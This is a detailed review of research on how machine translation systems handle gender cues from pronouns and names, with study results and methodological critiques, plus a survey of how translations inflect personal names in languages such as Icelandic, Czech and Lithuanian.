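| Microsoft Translator | 35.8% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Google Translate | 33.2% | 37.9% | 40.1% |

Both feminine and masculine adjectives produced more feminine nouns, but feminine ones had the larger effect. The published counts put DeepL's accuracy after "she" at 78% without an adjective, 84% with a masculine one and 90% with a feminine one. Its accuracy after "he" fell from 94% to 89% with feminine adjectives and hardly changed with masculine ones.

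The figures for the other two systems are less reliable because they exclude translations that were wrong or inconclusive. With masculine adjectives, these made up 19% of Microsoft's translations and 14% of Google's, compared with less than 6% without an adjective.

Troles and Schmid have no explanation for the effect of the masculine adjectives. In Ukrainian, where Ivanovs and colleagues saw something similar, having a second word that can mark gender may have contributed to the effect. This explanation fits German less well, because the adjective has the same ending in "der arrogante Entwickler" and "die arrogante Entwicklerin". Whatever the cause, a word can change the gender of a translation without suggesting that gender. A test that adds a name to a sentence therefore needs a comparison with some other added word, because any added word might have had the same effect.

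Troles and Schmid also avoided a flaw in the automatic scoring. DeepL translated "the cleaner" as "die Reinigungskraft", a grammatically feminine noun that can refer to a man or a woman. A program that checks only grammatical gender would count it as a feminine form. Troles and Schmid used a hand-made word list with a separate category for neutral nouns, and found no errors when they checked more than 2,600 classifications by hand. Only about 2% of the translations without an adjective had a neutral noun, so the flaw should not change the 2026 results much.

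They also tested sentences without a pronoun, such as "The [job] dances in the club". DeepL used the feminine in 11.9% of sentences with a verb that the software associated with women and in 6.6% of those with a verb it associated with men. The job had a much larger effect than the verb. DeepL used the feminine in 25.1% of cases for the third of jobs most strongly associated with women, and in less than 2% for all other jobs. If such a sentence includes a woman's name, there is no pronoun to help the name offset this low rate of feminine forms.

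### Adding a name

Among these researchers, only Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2025) combine a name with a pronoun, as in their sentence about the mechanic Anne. They tested Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian, but not German.

To measure variation, software rates how similar each of a sentence's 128 translations is to all the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The surprisal of a translation is −log(its average similarity), and the entropy of the sentence is the average surprisal of its translations. If all 128 are identical, the average similarity is 1 and the entropy is −log 1 = 0. If half have "el mecánico" and half "la mecánica", and the software rates the similarity between the two versions as 0, the average similarity is 0.5 and the entropy is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

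Entropy does not measure which gender is more common. A system that writes 120 masculine nouns and 8 feminine ones has the same spread of genders as one that writes 8 and 120. When the mechanic was "she", OPUS-MT used the feminine in 43 of 128 Spanish translations and 72 of 128 Ukrainian ones. After the researchers altered the system to weaken its associations between jobs and gender, these numbers rose to 55 and 128. Both changes are improvements, but entropy rose in Spanish, from 1.64 to 1.85, and fell in Ukrainian, from 2.75 to 2.05.

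To compare sentences, Staliūnaitė and colleagues divided each entropy by the average for the versions with "he", "she" and "they". In Spanish, the entropies for the three versions of the mechanic sentence were 0.75, 1.64 and 0.74, so the ratio for "she" is 1.64 ÷ 1.04, or about 1.6. They then estimated how much a name raises or lowers this ratio, and did the same for a simpler measure based only on the noun's gender.

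| Target language | OPUS-MT, whole translation | M2M100, whole translation | OPUS-MT, noun gender only | M2M100, noun gender only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.41 | +0.14 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| French | +0.54 | −0.12 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Ukrainian | −0.27 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Russian | +0.01 | −0.74 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

In the last two columns, the mix of masculine and feminine nouns hardly changed, so most of the variation that the names added or removed was probably elsewhere, such as in the wording or the spelling of the name. Russian could be a partial exception, because a Russian verb can be feminine while its noun stays masculine, and the simpler measure misses that. Staliūnaitė and colleagues interpret the results differently, taking the large numbers in the first two columns as evidence that names affect the translation of gender even when a pronoun is present.

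The direction of the effect also depends on the measure. When the sentences had names, a third version of entropy, which groups translations by meaning, fell sharply for OPUS-MT in all four languages, even though the main measure rose in Spanish and French. The study estimates more than 200 such effects on the main measure and tests each at the 5% level. About eleven would be significant by chance even if no cue had any effect, so a single significant result for a name would be weak evidence of a real effect.

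The experiment also used only one woman's name and one man's name per language: Carla and Gabriel for Spanish, Anne and Victor for French, and Anna and Ivan for Ukrainian and Russian. An effect could therefore be specific to "Anne" rather than common to women's names in general. The name always matched the pronoun, so the results cannot show which of the two a system follows when they conflict.

The repeated translations add information that Prior Bias doesn't capture. Manna and colleagues collected one translation per sentence, so a system that slightly favours the masculine every time would score the same as one that would never produce the feminine. When the mechanic was "they", OPUS-MT used only masculine nouns in all four languages. In Spanish and French, its translations varied less with "they" than with "he" or "she", although "they" leaves more possibilities open.

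*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026), the published version of the study, adds German, Italian and Greek and includes TowerPlus. It finds that models that translate accurately are not necessarily appropriately uncertain about gender. This is consistent with the results for TowerPlus, which uses pronouns well but has a strong default gender.

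### When German states the gender

Systems translating from German have the opposite problem, because the German noun usually gives the gender and they have to preserve it. Kappl tested this with WinoMTDE, a set of 288 German sentences adapted from WinoMT. In one, a female manager ("die Managerin") fires a male cleaner because she is angry. The article, the noun ending and the pronoun "sie" all show that the manager is a woman, but Google Translate's Spanish version used the masculine "el gerente".

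Kappl used German employment figures to decide which jobs count as stereotypical. Managers, for example, belong to a group that is 77% male. She translated the sentences into seven languages with five translation services and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini kept the right gender in 95.8% of the Spanish translations and 89.4% of the French ones, compared with 66.8% and 64.2% for Google Translate. The advantage for men averaged about 12 points across all systems and languages, but was under 3 for GPT-4o-mini.

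The scores for Russian were much lower, between 37.0% and 55.4%, partly because the software often failed to match the German noun to its translation and Kappl counted every such case as an error.

Kappl concludes that the bias comes from the systems and their training data, since the German sentences are not ambiguous. Another possible cause, which she does not test, is that some services translate between two foreign languages by way of English. "Managerin" would then become "manager", leaving only "she" to show the gender, and the system would be translating an ordinary WinoMT sentence into Spanish. In either case, the user gets a male manager from a text that clearly described a woman, and a name like "Gloria" gives a system less information about gender than "die Managerin" does.

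### From pronouns to names

None of these tests contains a sentence such as "The mechanic Victor said that she had completed the repair", in which the name and the pronoun point to different genders. A human translator would clearly treat Victor as a woman, because the pronoun specifies the gender and the name only suggests it. It is not known whether translation systems do the same.

For a sentence with a name and no pronoun, the 2026 figures give only a wide range. If the name "Gloria" had no effect on TowerPlus, it would be treated like "they", and about 11% of the German nouns would be feminine. If it had the same effect as "she", at least 80% would be. A system's accuracy with pronouns does little to narrow this range. In the simplified model above, suppose that "Gloria" adds 2 to the score in both systems. System B then handles her name as well as it handles "she". System A, which got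 every pronoun right, makes Gloria a male mechanic because the name is too weak to override its stronger default. The convolutional network in the 2022 test behaved much like System A, producing feminine nouns after "she" but hardly ever after a woman's name.

WinoMT is also harder than a test of names in one respect, because each sentence mentions two people and the pronoun often comes late. In "Gloria is the developer of the company", the name and the job both refer to the only person mentioned. Some errors in pronoun tests therefore come from linking the pronoun to the wrong person, which a simple sentence about Gloria would not cause.

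Even with such a test, researchers would disagree about how to score it. Wang and colleagues count "der Entwickler" as an error for Gloria. The ConGA guidelines and Saunders and Olsen treat a Gloria known only by name like "they", so either gender is acceptable. A system that writes "der Entwickler" for every Gloria therefore has zero accuracy by the first standard but makes no individual mistakes by the second, which shows its bias only in the overall results, where 100% of the translations are masculine.

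## Why are women's names misread more often than men's?

In the 2022 test, the commercial systems used the masculine noun for nearly every man's first name, but failed to use the feminine noun in 16% to 42% of the sentences with a woman's first name. Researchers have proposed four causes. The training texts may mention too few women, and most names may be too rare in them for a system to learn their gender. A system may also lose information when it splits an unfamiliar name into pieces. Finally, it may default to the masculine noun unless it associates the name strongly enough with women.

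A name can be a weak cue to gender because it is rare or because the system splits it into pieces. Both problems affect men's names too, and a system that guessed at random would misread women's and men's names equally often. Rarity and splitting therefore explain the gap only if women's names are rarer or split more often, or if something else favours the masculine.

### How a default turns a weak cue into a gap

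The following calculation is only an illustration. When TowerPlus translated sentences with "they" into German, it used about 8.4 masculine nouns for every feminine one. Suppose that a name favours one gender by 19 to 1, meaning that 19 of every 20 people with this name would have that gender in texts that mentioned equal numbers of women and men.

If the default and the name contribute independently, their odds multiply. For a man's name, both favour the masculine, so the odds of a masculine noun are 19 × 8.4, or about 160 to 1, and the system is right 99% of the time. For a woman's name, the name favours the feminine but the default still favours the masculine, so the odds of a feminine noun are 19 ÷ 8.4, or about 2.3 to 1, and the system is right only 69% of the time. Without the default, it would be right 95% of the time for both men's and women's names.

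| How strongly the name favours one gender | Right form for women | Right form for men |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 26% | 96% |
| 8.4 to 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 19 to 1 | 69% | 99% |
| 100 to 1 | 92% | 99.9% |

The first row corresponds to the most ambiguous names that Wang and colleagues' three-to-one rule allowed. Strengthening the cue from 3:1 to 100:1 adds 66 points for women and about 4 for men, so if something makes names weaker cues, almost all the added errors will be about women.

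The illustration also assumes that the system picks each form as often as the odds suggest, but many systems always write the more likely form. With the same default, such a system would choose the right form for a woman's name only if the name favored the feminine by more than 8.4 to 1. In practice, the default also varies with the job and is weaker for "nurse" than for "mechanic".

### Switching off the pronoun

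In 2026, Manna and colleagues published an experiment testing whether a feminine cue has to override a masculine default. They worked with attention heads, small units of the network that use information from earlier words to help predict the next one. Each head gives every earlier word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. TowerInstruct has 1,024 heads, while GemmaX2 and TowerPlus have 672 each.

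In their 2025 study of three older systems, Manna and colleagues found that "she" tended to draw stronger and more concentrated weights than "he". Most of their feminine examples involved jobs held mostly by women, so the pattern could have come from the job. A large weight also does not prove that a head affects the translation. The 2026 experiment tested for such an effect by disabling heads and observing what changed.

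The researchers started with sentence pairs in which a model had correctly followed both "he" and "she". They kept the pairs in which the model also gave the right article a higher probability than the wrong one, which left 336 to 765 pairs for each model and language. They then ranked the attention heads, separately for "he" and "she", by how much weight each head gave to the pronoun while the model was writing the article and the job noun.

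Next, they set the output of the top-ranked head to zero, then the outputs of the top two, and so on up to 20. Each time, they recorded the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows how often the model switched to the wrong article.

| Model and target language | Heads disabled | Feminine became masculine | Masculine became feminine |
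|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct, Italian | 4 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| TowerInstruct, French | 5 | 79.1% | 4.3% |
| TowerInstruct, Spanish | 6 | 74.7% | 6.2% |
| GemmaX2, Italian | 12 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| GemmaX2, French | 17 | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| GemmaX2, Spanish | 17 | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| TowerPlus, Italian | 7 | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| TowerPlus, French | 16 | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| TowerPlus, Spanish | 15 | 19.2% | 0.6% |

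Disabling fewer than 3% of the heads removed many feminine forms but hardly any masculine ones. Disabling as many as 20 random heads made almost no difference, so the loss was not a side effect of general damage. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers chose the number of heads for each row based on where the effect levelled off.

TowerInstruct's results fit the idea of a default particularly well. When the pronoun was "she" and the top heads were disabled, it preferred the masculine article in 74% to 79% of cases, close to the 73% to 78% of nouns it made masculine with "they". It behaved roughly as if the pronoun no longer showed a gender. TowerPlus kept most of its feminine articles despite a stronger default, so information about "she" must also reach the article through other parts of that model.

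But the default does not explain everything. If "he" had lost its effect on TowerInstruct in the same way, about a quarter of the masculine articles should have become feminine, but fewer than a tenth did. One possible reason is that information about "he" also travels through heads that the ranking missed because it counted only direct attention to the pronoun. Manna and colleagues acknowledge that the masculine may have a separate or more widely distributed mechanism.

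The job also mattered in some models. When GemmaX2 translated into Italian, 69.8% of the feminine articles became masculine for jobs held mostly by men, compared with 31.3% for jobs held mostly by women. In TowerPlus, the two groups hardly differed.

The researchers left German out of this experiment because its articles are ambiguous. They did measure attention weights in German, and all the models gave "she" more weight than "he", as in the other languages.

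The experiment used only pronouns as cues, not names, so applying its result to "Gloria" in German is an inference. A system could learn the gender of "she" from millions of examples that all point the same way, but it has to learn the gender of each name separately, and may use different attention heads to do so. The experiment is still the strongest evidence for any of the four causes, because it changed the suspected mechanism and had a control.

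### Where the default comes from

Rescigno and colleagues found that two translation systems based on language models turned gender-ambiguous English into masculine forms far more often than feminine ones. They conclude that the systems actively apply a masculine rule rather than merely lacking information. But their counts are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the systems reproduce the proportions of masculine and feminine forms in their training texts.

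Wang and colleagues take the simpler view that the cause is texts that mention women much less often than men, but they do not count the mentions. *SeamlessM4T*, a 2023 paper on a translation system of that name, reports that masculine nouns and pronouns predominate in most of the English datasets it examined. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that men spoke 67% of the sentences in the English-French collection of European Parliament proceedings. The speaker's gender matters for translating "I am a teacher", but the 67% figure does not measure how often the speeches mention women.

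Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, counted basic words for people, such as "woman", "father" and "grandmother", in 55 languages. Masculine words were more common on average, but not consistently in German. Converted from percentages into numbers of words, the German results are:

| German text | Feminine words | Masculine words |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style test sentences | 25 | 13 |
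| News test sentences | 75 | 89 |
| Sample of web pages | about 3,100 | about 2,100 |

The first two samples are too small to show much. The web sample is larger and closer to what developers use for training, and it contains more feminine words than masculine ones. Part of the difference may come from "Frau", which means both "woman" and "Mrs", whereas "Mann" (man) is not a title. Even so, the table does not support the claim that German texts rarely mention women.

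German texts use far fewer feminine than masculine nouns for jobs. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2023) looked for the German names of 40 jobs in about a million sentence pairs. It found 1,351 feminine forms and roughly 12,900 masculine ones, or 9.6 masculine forms for every feminine one. Only seven forms had the gender-fair ending "*in".

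Many of the masculine forms must be generic, so the ratio does not show that the texts mention nearly ten men for every woman. But a system learning to translate "developer" is trained on "Entwickler" either way, so the generic masculine can strengthen the default even when the writer also had women in mind. A shortage of feminine job nouns is therefore a better-supported explanation than a shortage of women.

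### What a system can learn from a line with a name

A translation system learns little about women's names from a text, even one that mentions many women, unless the text links those names to feminine words. Saunders and Olsen counted how often such links occur in English-German training material. They did not run a translation system, so their counts describe the evidence available to a system but do not measure what it learns.

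They searched for capitalised words that appear unchanged in both languages, which finds most personal names but also place names such as "Portugal". They then used grammar software to find masculine or feminine German words grammatically linked to the likely name. Finally, two annotators checked samples of 100 lines by hand.

| | Film subtitles | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | 5.85 million | 1.90 million |
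| Lines with a likely name | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| Share of these that contain a personal name | 80% | 33% |
| Lines with a personal name, corrected | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Lines with "he", "she" or a related form | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Lines with both a likely name and a pronoun | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Lines with a likely name and a gendered German word, but no pronoun | 4.2% | 17.7% |
| Share of these where the German word refers to the named person | 32% | 22% |

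Each corrected share is the product of the two rows above it. The search also missed a few names. Including them would bring the totals to roughly 13% for subtitles and 10% for the parliament, based on the same hand checks.

The 17.7% figure for the parliament needs a different correction, because Saunders and Olsen noticed that matches with a gendered word attached were more often people. But the last row already excludes matches that are not people. Multiplying the last two rows shows that about 3.9% of parliamentary lines and 1.3% of subtitle lines have a gendered word that refers to the named person and no pronoun to show that person's gender.

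The subtitles therefore contain roughly two lines with an unrelated gendered word for each line with a related one. A system could learn a false link from the unrelated ones. Suppose a training line pairs "Gloria called the doctor" with "Gloria rief den Arzt an". Training adjusts the network to make the masculine "den Arzt" more probable given this English sentence. Some of the adjustment may affect the numbers that represent "Gloria", although Gloria is not the doctor. After many such lines, her name could make the network more likely to produce a masculine job noun.

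Modern systems often avoid this mistake by learning from sentence structure which person each word refers to. The problem also affects men's names. In the French subtitles, masculine words attached to "John" outnumbered feminine ones by only 2.2 to 1, although hardly any Johns are women. If a system learned only a weak masculine link for "John", the masculine default would still favour the right gender, whereas for "Gloria" it would make a misreading more likely.

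Lines with a pronoun are better training data, but there are few of them. In these lines, the German word referred to the named person in 65% of the subtitle sample and 77% of the parliamentary one. The samples are small, but they give good evidence of how often false links could form. There is no measurement of how much harm such links do.

### Rare names

A few names are very common and most are rare, so most names appear only a handful of times in a system's training text. Wang and colleagues suggest that systems never learn the rare names properly. They point out that systems with more training text generally showed less bias. Their own transformer used the feminine for 26% of women's first names when trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs, and for none when trained on 209,500. But a larger collection contains more examples of every kind, including feminine nouns, so the comparison does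 not isolate the effect of rare names.

Their attempted remedy is a better test of whether the errors came only from a shortage of sentences about women. During training, they randomly replaced names with others of the same gender, so that rare names appeared about as often as common ones. This added no sentences about women, yet in the larger system accuracy rose by 28 points for women's full names and fell by 3 points for men's. The shortage therefore cannot have been the only problem. Evening out the names helped much less in the smaller system, which had little text to learn from. Accuracy for women there rose only from 1% to 15%.

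The replacement also put each name into more varied sentences, so frequency alone may not explain the gain. A more direct test would compare accuracy for common and rare women's names, but the published results do not list individual names. The evidence for the rare-name explanation is therefore moderate and indirect.

### Word pieces

Translation systems use a program called a tokenizer to split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. In Wang and colleagues' larger system, that vocabulary had about 30,000 entries. Common words are usually a single piece, while rarer words are split into several. "Gloria" might be one piece and "Adalynn" three. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) cites work by Wolfe and Caliskan that found language models split less common names more often.

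Splitting a name into pieces could make its gender harder to learn, because the system has to combine pieces that also occur in other words. It could also help, since an ending such as "-a" hints at the gender even when the whole name is new. Rare names are the most likely to be split, so an effect of splitting is easy to confuse with an effect of rarity.

Eluz and colleagues separated the effect of splitting words from that of word frequency for job nouns. In German, OPUS-MT's tokenizer split feminine nouns into more pieces than masculine ones, and left few feminine nouns whole. The larger this difference was for a pair of nouns, the more the system tended to favour the masculine, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). But when the researchers accounted for how often each noun occurred in the training text, they found no significant link between the number of pieces and accuracy (p =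 0.78). With only 67 pairs of nouns, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

The researchers then tested both suspected causes by modifying OPUS-MT. They trained it further on equal numbers of sentences of the form "He is the [job]" and "She is the [job]", adjusting only the numbers that represent word pieces. In a second version, they also added the job nouns to the vocabulary so that the tokenizer would keep them whole. This version reduced the advantage for men in German from 9.6 points to 1.1, mostly because of the balanced sentences. Keeping the nouns whole helped little and lowered the BLEU score by more than two points. However, the advantage for stereotypical jobs grew from 12.5 points to 21.7.

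They also cite supporting evidence from Libovický and colleagues, who found that systems translating into German and Czech letter by letter, without word pieces, were about as biased as ordinary ones.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) gives some reason not to rule out tokenization as an explanation. It compares strings that barely made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that barely missed it. Language models assigned a string significantly higher probability when it was a single token, and the effect grew during training. Most of the models were small and trained only on English. If the effect carries over to German, it could favour "Entwickler" over "Entwicklerin". It would matter less after an article, because "der" or "die" has usually already fixed the gender.

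These experiments concern a system's output, but names are mainly part of its input, so the evidence that splitting causes errors with women's names is the weakest of the four. A proper test would compare women's names that are equally common in the training text but split into different numbers of pieces. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) already sorts 5,748 American first names by how many pieces three language models' tokenizers split them into. The next step would be to put such names into German translation templates.

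## What goes wrong when the name itself must take a case ending?

A German translation of "Gloria is the developer of the company" changes the words around "Gloria" but not the name. Many other languages also put endings on the name, and the right ending can depend on whether the person is a man or a woman. A wrong ending can misstate the person's gender even if every other word is correct.

### How much a name changes

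Names change little in German. A name takes -s in the genitive, as in "Luthers Briefe" (Luther's letters), and otherwise usually stays the same. The title or article before it shows the other cases. In the dative, for example, "Herr Müller" becomes "Herrn Müller" and "der Präsident Macron" becomes "dem Präsidenten Macron". Translation systems handle this well. Fischer and Volk (2025), in *Name Consistency in LLM-based Machine Translation of Historical Texts*, cite an earlier test between English and German in which names and technical terms were among the best-handled categories, with scores above 90%.

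Lecuit, Maurel and Vitas (2011), in *La traduction des noms propres*, compared how translations of Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days* treat 52 of its most frequent names. The German version kept the French spelling in 80% of cases, the Polish version in 31% and the Serbian version in 5%. Case endings only partly explain the difference, because Serbian writers also respell foreign names by sound ("Fix" becomes "Fiks"). The Polish translator put an apostrophe before the ending of some foreign names, as in "Cromarty'ego", but gave "Passepartout" no endings at all. In the Serbian version, Passepartout appears in nine forms. Four are case forms of "Paspartu", and five are forms of "Paspartuov", an adjective meaning "Passepartout's".

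The table below adds a Slovene example from *Multilingual person name recognition and transliteration* (Pouliquen, Steinberger and colleagues) and a Lithuanian one from *Rule-based Morphological Inflection Improves Neural Terminology Translation* (Xu and Carpuat, 2021). Lithuanian translators usually give a foreign man's name a masculine ending even when the name is the subject of the sentence, so "Johnson" becomes "Johnsonas" in the nominative.

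| Language | Number of cases | Name as subject | Name in another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4 | Luther | Luthers (genitive) |
| Icelandic | 4 | Helga | Helgu (all other cases) |
| Slovene | 6 | Donald Rumsfeld | Donaldu Rumsfeldu (dative) |
| Polish | 7 | Cromarty | Cromarty'ego (genitive or accusative) |
| Lithuanian | 7 | Johnsonas | Johnsono (genitive) |
| Czech | 7 | Merkelová | Merkelové (genitive or dative) |

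Czech women's surnames usually differ from men's in every case, so Mr Novák's wife is normally Ms Nováková. Czech newspapers have traditionally added the feminine ending to foreign women's surnames too, turning Angela Merkel into "Angela Merkelová". A translator who reads only "Novak resigned" in English must therefore decide whether Novak is a man or a woman before writing the surname in Czech. Even a correct guess no longer guarantees the right form, because since 2022 Czech women have been free to register a surname without the feminine ending.

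*Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) describes how Polish noun endings depend on gender as well as case. A man's surname that ends in a consonant takes case endings, but a woman's does not. "A letter from Nowak" is therefore "list od Nowaka" if Nowak is a man and "list od Nowak" if Nowak is a woman. A system that copies the surname unchanged produces the woman's form even when Nowak is a man.

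### How Helga becomes Helgi

In Icelandic, copying a name can turn a woman into a man. Many common Icelandic names come in pairs such as "Gunni" and "Gunna" or "Helgi" and "Helga", and the two names in a pair share a form:

| | Nominative | Accusative, dative and genitive |
|---|---|---|
| Helgi (a man) | Helgi | Helga |
| Helga (a woman) | Helga | Helgu |

*Killing Two Flies with One Stone* (Ármannsson, Hafsteinsson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Helga dreams of flying". The subject of an Icelandic verb is usually in the nominative, but "dreyma" (to dream) takes a subject in the accusative, so the correct translation is "Helgu dreymir um að fljúga". If a system copies the name unchanged and writes "Helga dreymir um að fljúga", the sentence is still grammatical, but it means that a man called Helgi dreams of flying, because "Helga" is also the accusative of "Helgi".

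Copying the man's name is less harmful because "Helgi dreymir um að fljúga" is ungrammatical. An Icelandic reader will notice the mistake and can still tell who is dreaming, whereas no one can notice the mistake with Helga without seeing the English.

A translation can also turn a man into a woman, but only if the system wrongly changes the ending of his name. "Helgi sleeps" is "Helgi sefur", because this verb takes a nominative subject, and "Helga sefur" would mean that a woman is sleeping. Copying the name unchanged seems the more likely mistake in translation from English, where names have no case endings, but Ármannsson and colleagues do not publish separate scores for men's and women's names.

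An Icelandic reader may not be able to correct this impression from the rest of the sentence. In German, "Entwicklerin" shows that the developer is a woman, even if her name is wrong. But few Icelandic job nouns come in masculine and feminine pairs, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a critique of Icelandic tests for language models, and a masculine job noun is correct for a person of any gender. The ending of the name may therefore be the only sign that Helga is a woman.

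### The 2024 test

Ármannsson and colleagues took 45 such pairs from a database of Icelandic word forms and wrote simple English sentences whose translations should put the names into each of the four cases. They chose these pairs because the systems they tried beforehand seemed to pick the endings at random. They also included common English names, to check that systems left them unchanged. Another 52 names were of places with established Icelandic names, such as "Copenhagen", which has to become "Kaupmannahöfn" with the right ending.

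Software scored each translation by reducing its words to their dictionary forms and checking whether the expected name appeared in the expected case. The table shows the share of correct names for six of the 17 systems.

| System | People's names | Place names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Aya23 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Tower (70 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| The researchers' own system | 0.59 | 0.47 |
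| Claude 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.47 | 0.32 |

GPT-4 scored best on people's names but still missed a third of them. Ármannsson and colleagues doubt their own scoring, which they did not check by hand for names. A good translation may use a verb they did not expect, and that verb may need a different case. This happened most with sentences of the form "X cares for Y". They expected a phrase that puts X in the dative and Y in the accusative, but the systems used many other wordings, some of them acceptable, and the software marked the names wrong. The researchers still think the low scores mainly reflect the difficulty of the task.

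That flaw makes the systems look worse than they are, but another may make them look better. The score for people appears to combine Icelandic names with English ones, which mostly stay unchanged in Icelandic. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the names were English. A system that copied every name would get those right, along with the quarter of the Icelandic names that belong in the nominative, and would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Only two of the 17 systems scored higher. Aya23's results fit this explanation. It came close to GPT-4 on people but got almost no place names right, and copying does not help with place names.

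GPT-4's score of 0.67 therefore does not mean that it handled two-thirds of Icelandic names such as Helga correctly. Its true accuracy on these names could be much lower, and the ranking of the systems could also change.

### Icelandic since 2024

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 are several generations old, and nobody seems to have rerun the name test. Icelandic researchers submitted two other tests to the same annual competition in 2025, but *Up to Par?* (Sigurdsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) covers sports vocabulary, and *Automated Evaluation for Terminology Translation Related to the EEA Agreement* (Hauksdottir and Steingrimsson, 2025) covers official terms.

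The nearest thing to a newer score comes from a test by the Icelandic company Miðeind, in which language models inflect 300 adjective-noun pairs in all four cases, singular and plural. The best model on Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* got about 91% right, so the best models can evidently produce most Icelandic endings. But the test uses ordinary words and does not involve translation, so a model could do well on it and still write "Helga" instead of "Helgu" when translating "Helga dreams".

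Miðeind also runs a translation service called Erlendur, which translates with a large language model and then tidies up the result. In the 2025 competition, only a human translator and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above it for English to Icelandic. Even so, Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* that language models still produced ungrammatical sentences and invented words in Icelandic. They pass every translation through a grammar corrector, which mostly repairs wrong inflections and odd prepositions. The corrector processes only the Icelandic text, so it has no error to fix in "Helga dreymir um að fljúga", which is grammatical on its own.

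A model can also wrongly match other words to the gender of a name. In "María is a good driver", the Icelandic adjective has to agree with the masculine noun "bílstjóri" (driver), not with María, so the correct translation is "María er góður bílstjóri". A model that wrote the feminine "góð" instead of the masculine "góður" would be wrongly matching the adjective to María. *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson, 2025) tested two models on sentences of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 68.2% right and GPT-4o 63.6%, which corresponds to 15 and 14 of 22 sentences. The published scores do not show how many of the errors were of this type, and a difference of one sentence is too small to show which model is better.

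### Names in 16th-century letters

Translators from Latin have to remove case endings from names instead of adding them. Fischer and Volk studied this in the correspondence of the Zurich reformer Heinrich Bullinger, which consists of about 12,000 letters, mostly in Latin and the rest largely in early modern German. "Bulingero" has to become "Bullinger", and "Tiguro" has to become "Zürich". Bullinger's own name occurs in as many as 200 forms, because it took case endings and spelling was not fixed.

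Language models translate these letters into modern English and German, but Fischer and Volk measured accuracy only for German. They chose the names of 30 people and 30 places, from very common to rare in the letters, and had GPT-4o translate sentences containing up to 20 forms of each name. They tried eight set-ups, with and without surrounding sentences, historical background and a specialised instruction. GPT-4o translated 59% to 64% of people's names correctly, and 85% to 93% of place names.

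The model did much better with famous people's names, scoring about 80% on the ten most frequent people and about 50% on the ten rarest. It scored between 64% and 71% on people with a Wikipedia article and between 43% and 54% on people without one. These results are more direct evidence about rare names than the 2022 test provides, but they concern the form of the name, not the person's gender. Fischer and Volk did not compare women's names with men's.

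Most mistakes with people's names were wrong modern forms. The model wrote "Pellicanus" where the accepted German name is "Pellikan", and it turned "Iohanni Miscovio" (the Pole Jan Myszkowski) into "Johann Miscovius". Some mistakes were minor, such as "Rodolf" where the reference list had "Rudolf", so a reader could identify more people than the 60% suggests. A few were completely misleading, as when the model placed the Valtellina, which is in Italy, in the Swiss canton of Valais.

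The scoring accepted a name in any German case, so "Luther" passed even where the sentence needed "Luthers". The study therefore does not measure how well GPT-4o puts endings on German names.

When the prompt also said whom or what the name referred to, accuracy rose to 98.8% for people and 100% for places. The suggestion contains the answer, so these figures show only that the model uses a name it is given. Somebody still has to find the names in the text and identify the people. Asking GPT-4o to do part of that work by putting tags around the translated name lowered its accuracy on place names to 57%.

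### Supplying a name and inflecting it by rule

A publisher can give the translation system a list of approved names. Such lists normally contain base forms, like a dictionary, but a sentence may need another form. Older systems could force a listed word into the translation exactly as given. *GLOSS-MT* (2026) notes that this method guarantees that the word appears but handles inflection poorly.

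Xu and Carpuat run a grammar program before the translation system. In one of their examples, a man is accused of assaulting his father, Todd Palin, and the list contains the Lithuanian base form "Palinas". The program analyses the English sentence and finds that "Palin" belongs to the object of "assaulting". It applies a rule that objects are normally accusative, takes the number from the English word and the gender from the Lithuanian base form, and looks up the accusative singular, "Paliną". The translation system then receives this form and builds a sentence around it. Without this step, the system wrote "Toddas Palinas", as if the father were the subject.

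They tested the method on German health texts and Lithuanian news. The table shows how often the translation contained the same form as a human translation, counting only words whose ending had to change from the base form.

| What the system received | German | Lithuanian |
|---|---|---|
| No listed word | 43.0% | 21.2% |
| Base form, forced in unchanged | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Form inflected by rule, forced in | 51.0% | 42.4% |
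| Base form, with a system trained to inflect it | 63.6% | 31.1% |
| Form inflected by rule, with the same trained system | 68.0% | 39.4% |

For these words, forcing in the base form was far worse than supplying nothing. The rules recovered this loss in both languages and brought a further gain in Lithuanian. A computer scientist who did not know Lithuanian wrote the Lithuanian rules in about six hours. The German figures are weak evidence about names, because the words were medical terms such as "Appendizitis", but the Lithuanian list did include names. As in the Icelandic test, a good translation with a different sentence structure would count as an error.

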